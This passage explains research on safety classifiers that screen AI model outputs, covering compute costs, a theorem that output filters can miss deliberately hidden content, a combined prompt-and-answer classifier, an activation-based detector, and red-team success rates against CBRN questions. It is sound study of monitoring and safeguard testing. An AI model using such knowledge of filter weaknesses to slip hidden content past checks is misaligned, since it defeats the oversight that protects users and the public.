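Ball and colleagues conclude that developers should spend at least as much computing power on safety as on capability. If the checker uses as much computing power as the model, each answer takes roughly twice as much, and the user may wait longer for it. Ball and colleagues also ask why an operator who has a trustworthy checker as capable as the model shouldn't let the checker write the answers.

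Demirkiran and Ernstberger's comparison of small and large guards suggests that a stronger checker should also reduce accidental misses. But a checker with as much computing power as the model can still miss deliberately hidden content, because the theorem about output filters applies even to a checker that runs for longer than the model.

Giving a smaller checker more information takes less compute. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the older system.

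The team then added a small detector that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. This detector screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger check. The final system used less than a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

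Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not carry over to insults or personal data. The results also don't refute Ball and colleagues' theorems, which are about filters without access to the model's internals. An operator who rents a model usually doesn't have access to its activations, nor does a separate filtering service that receives only the text.
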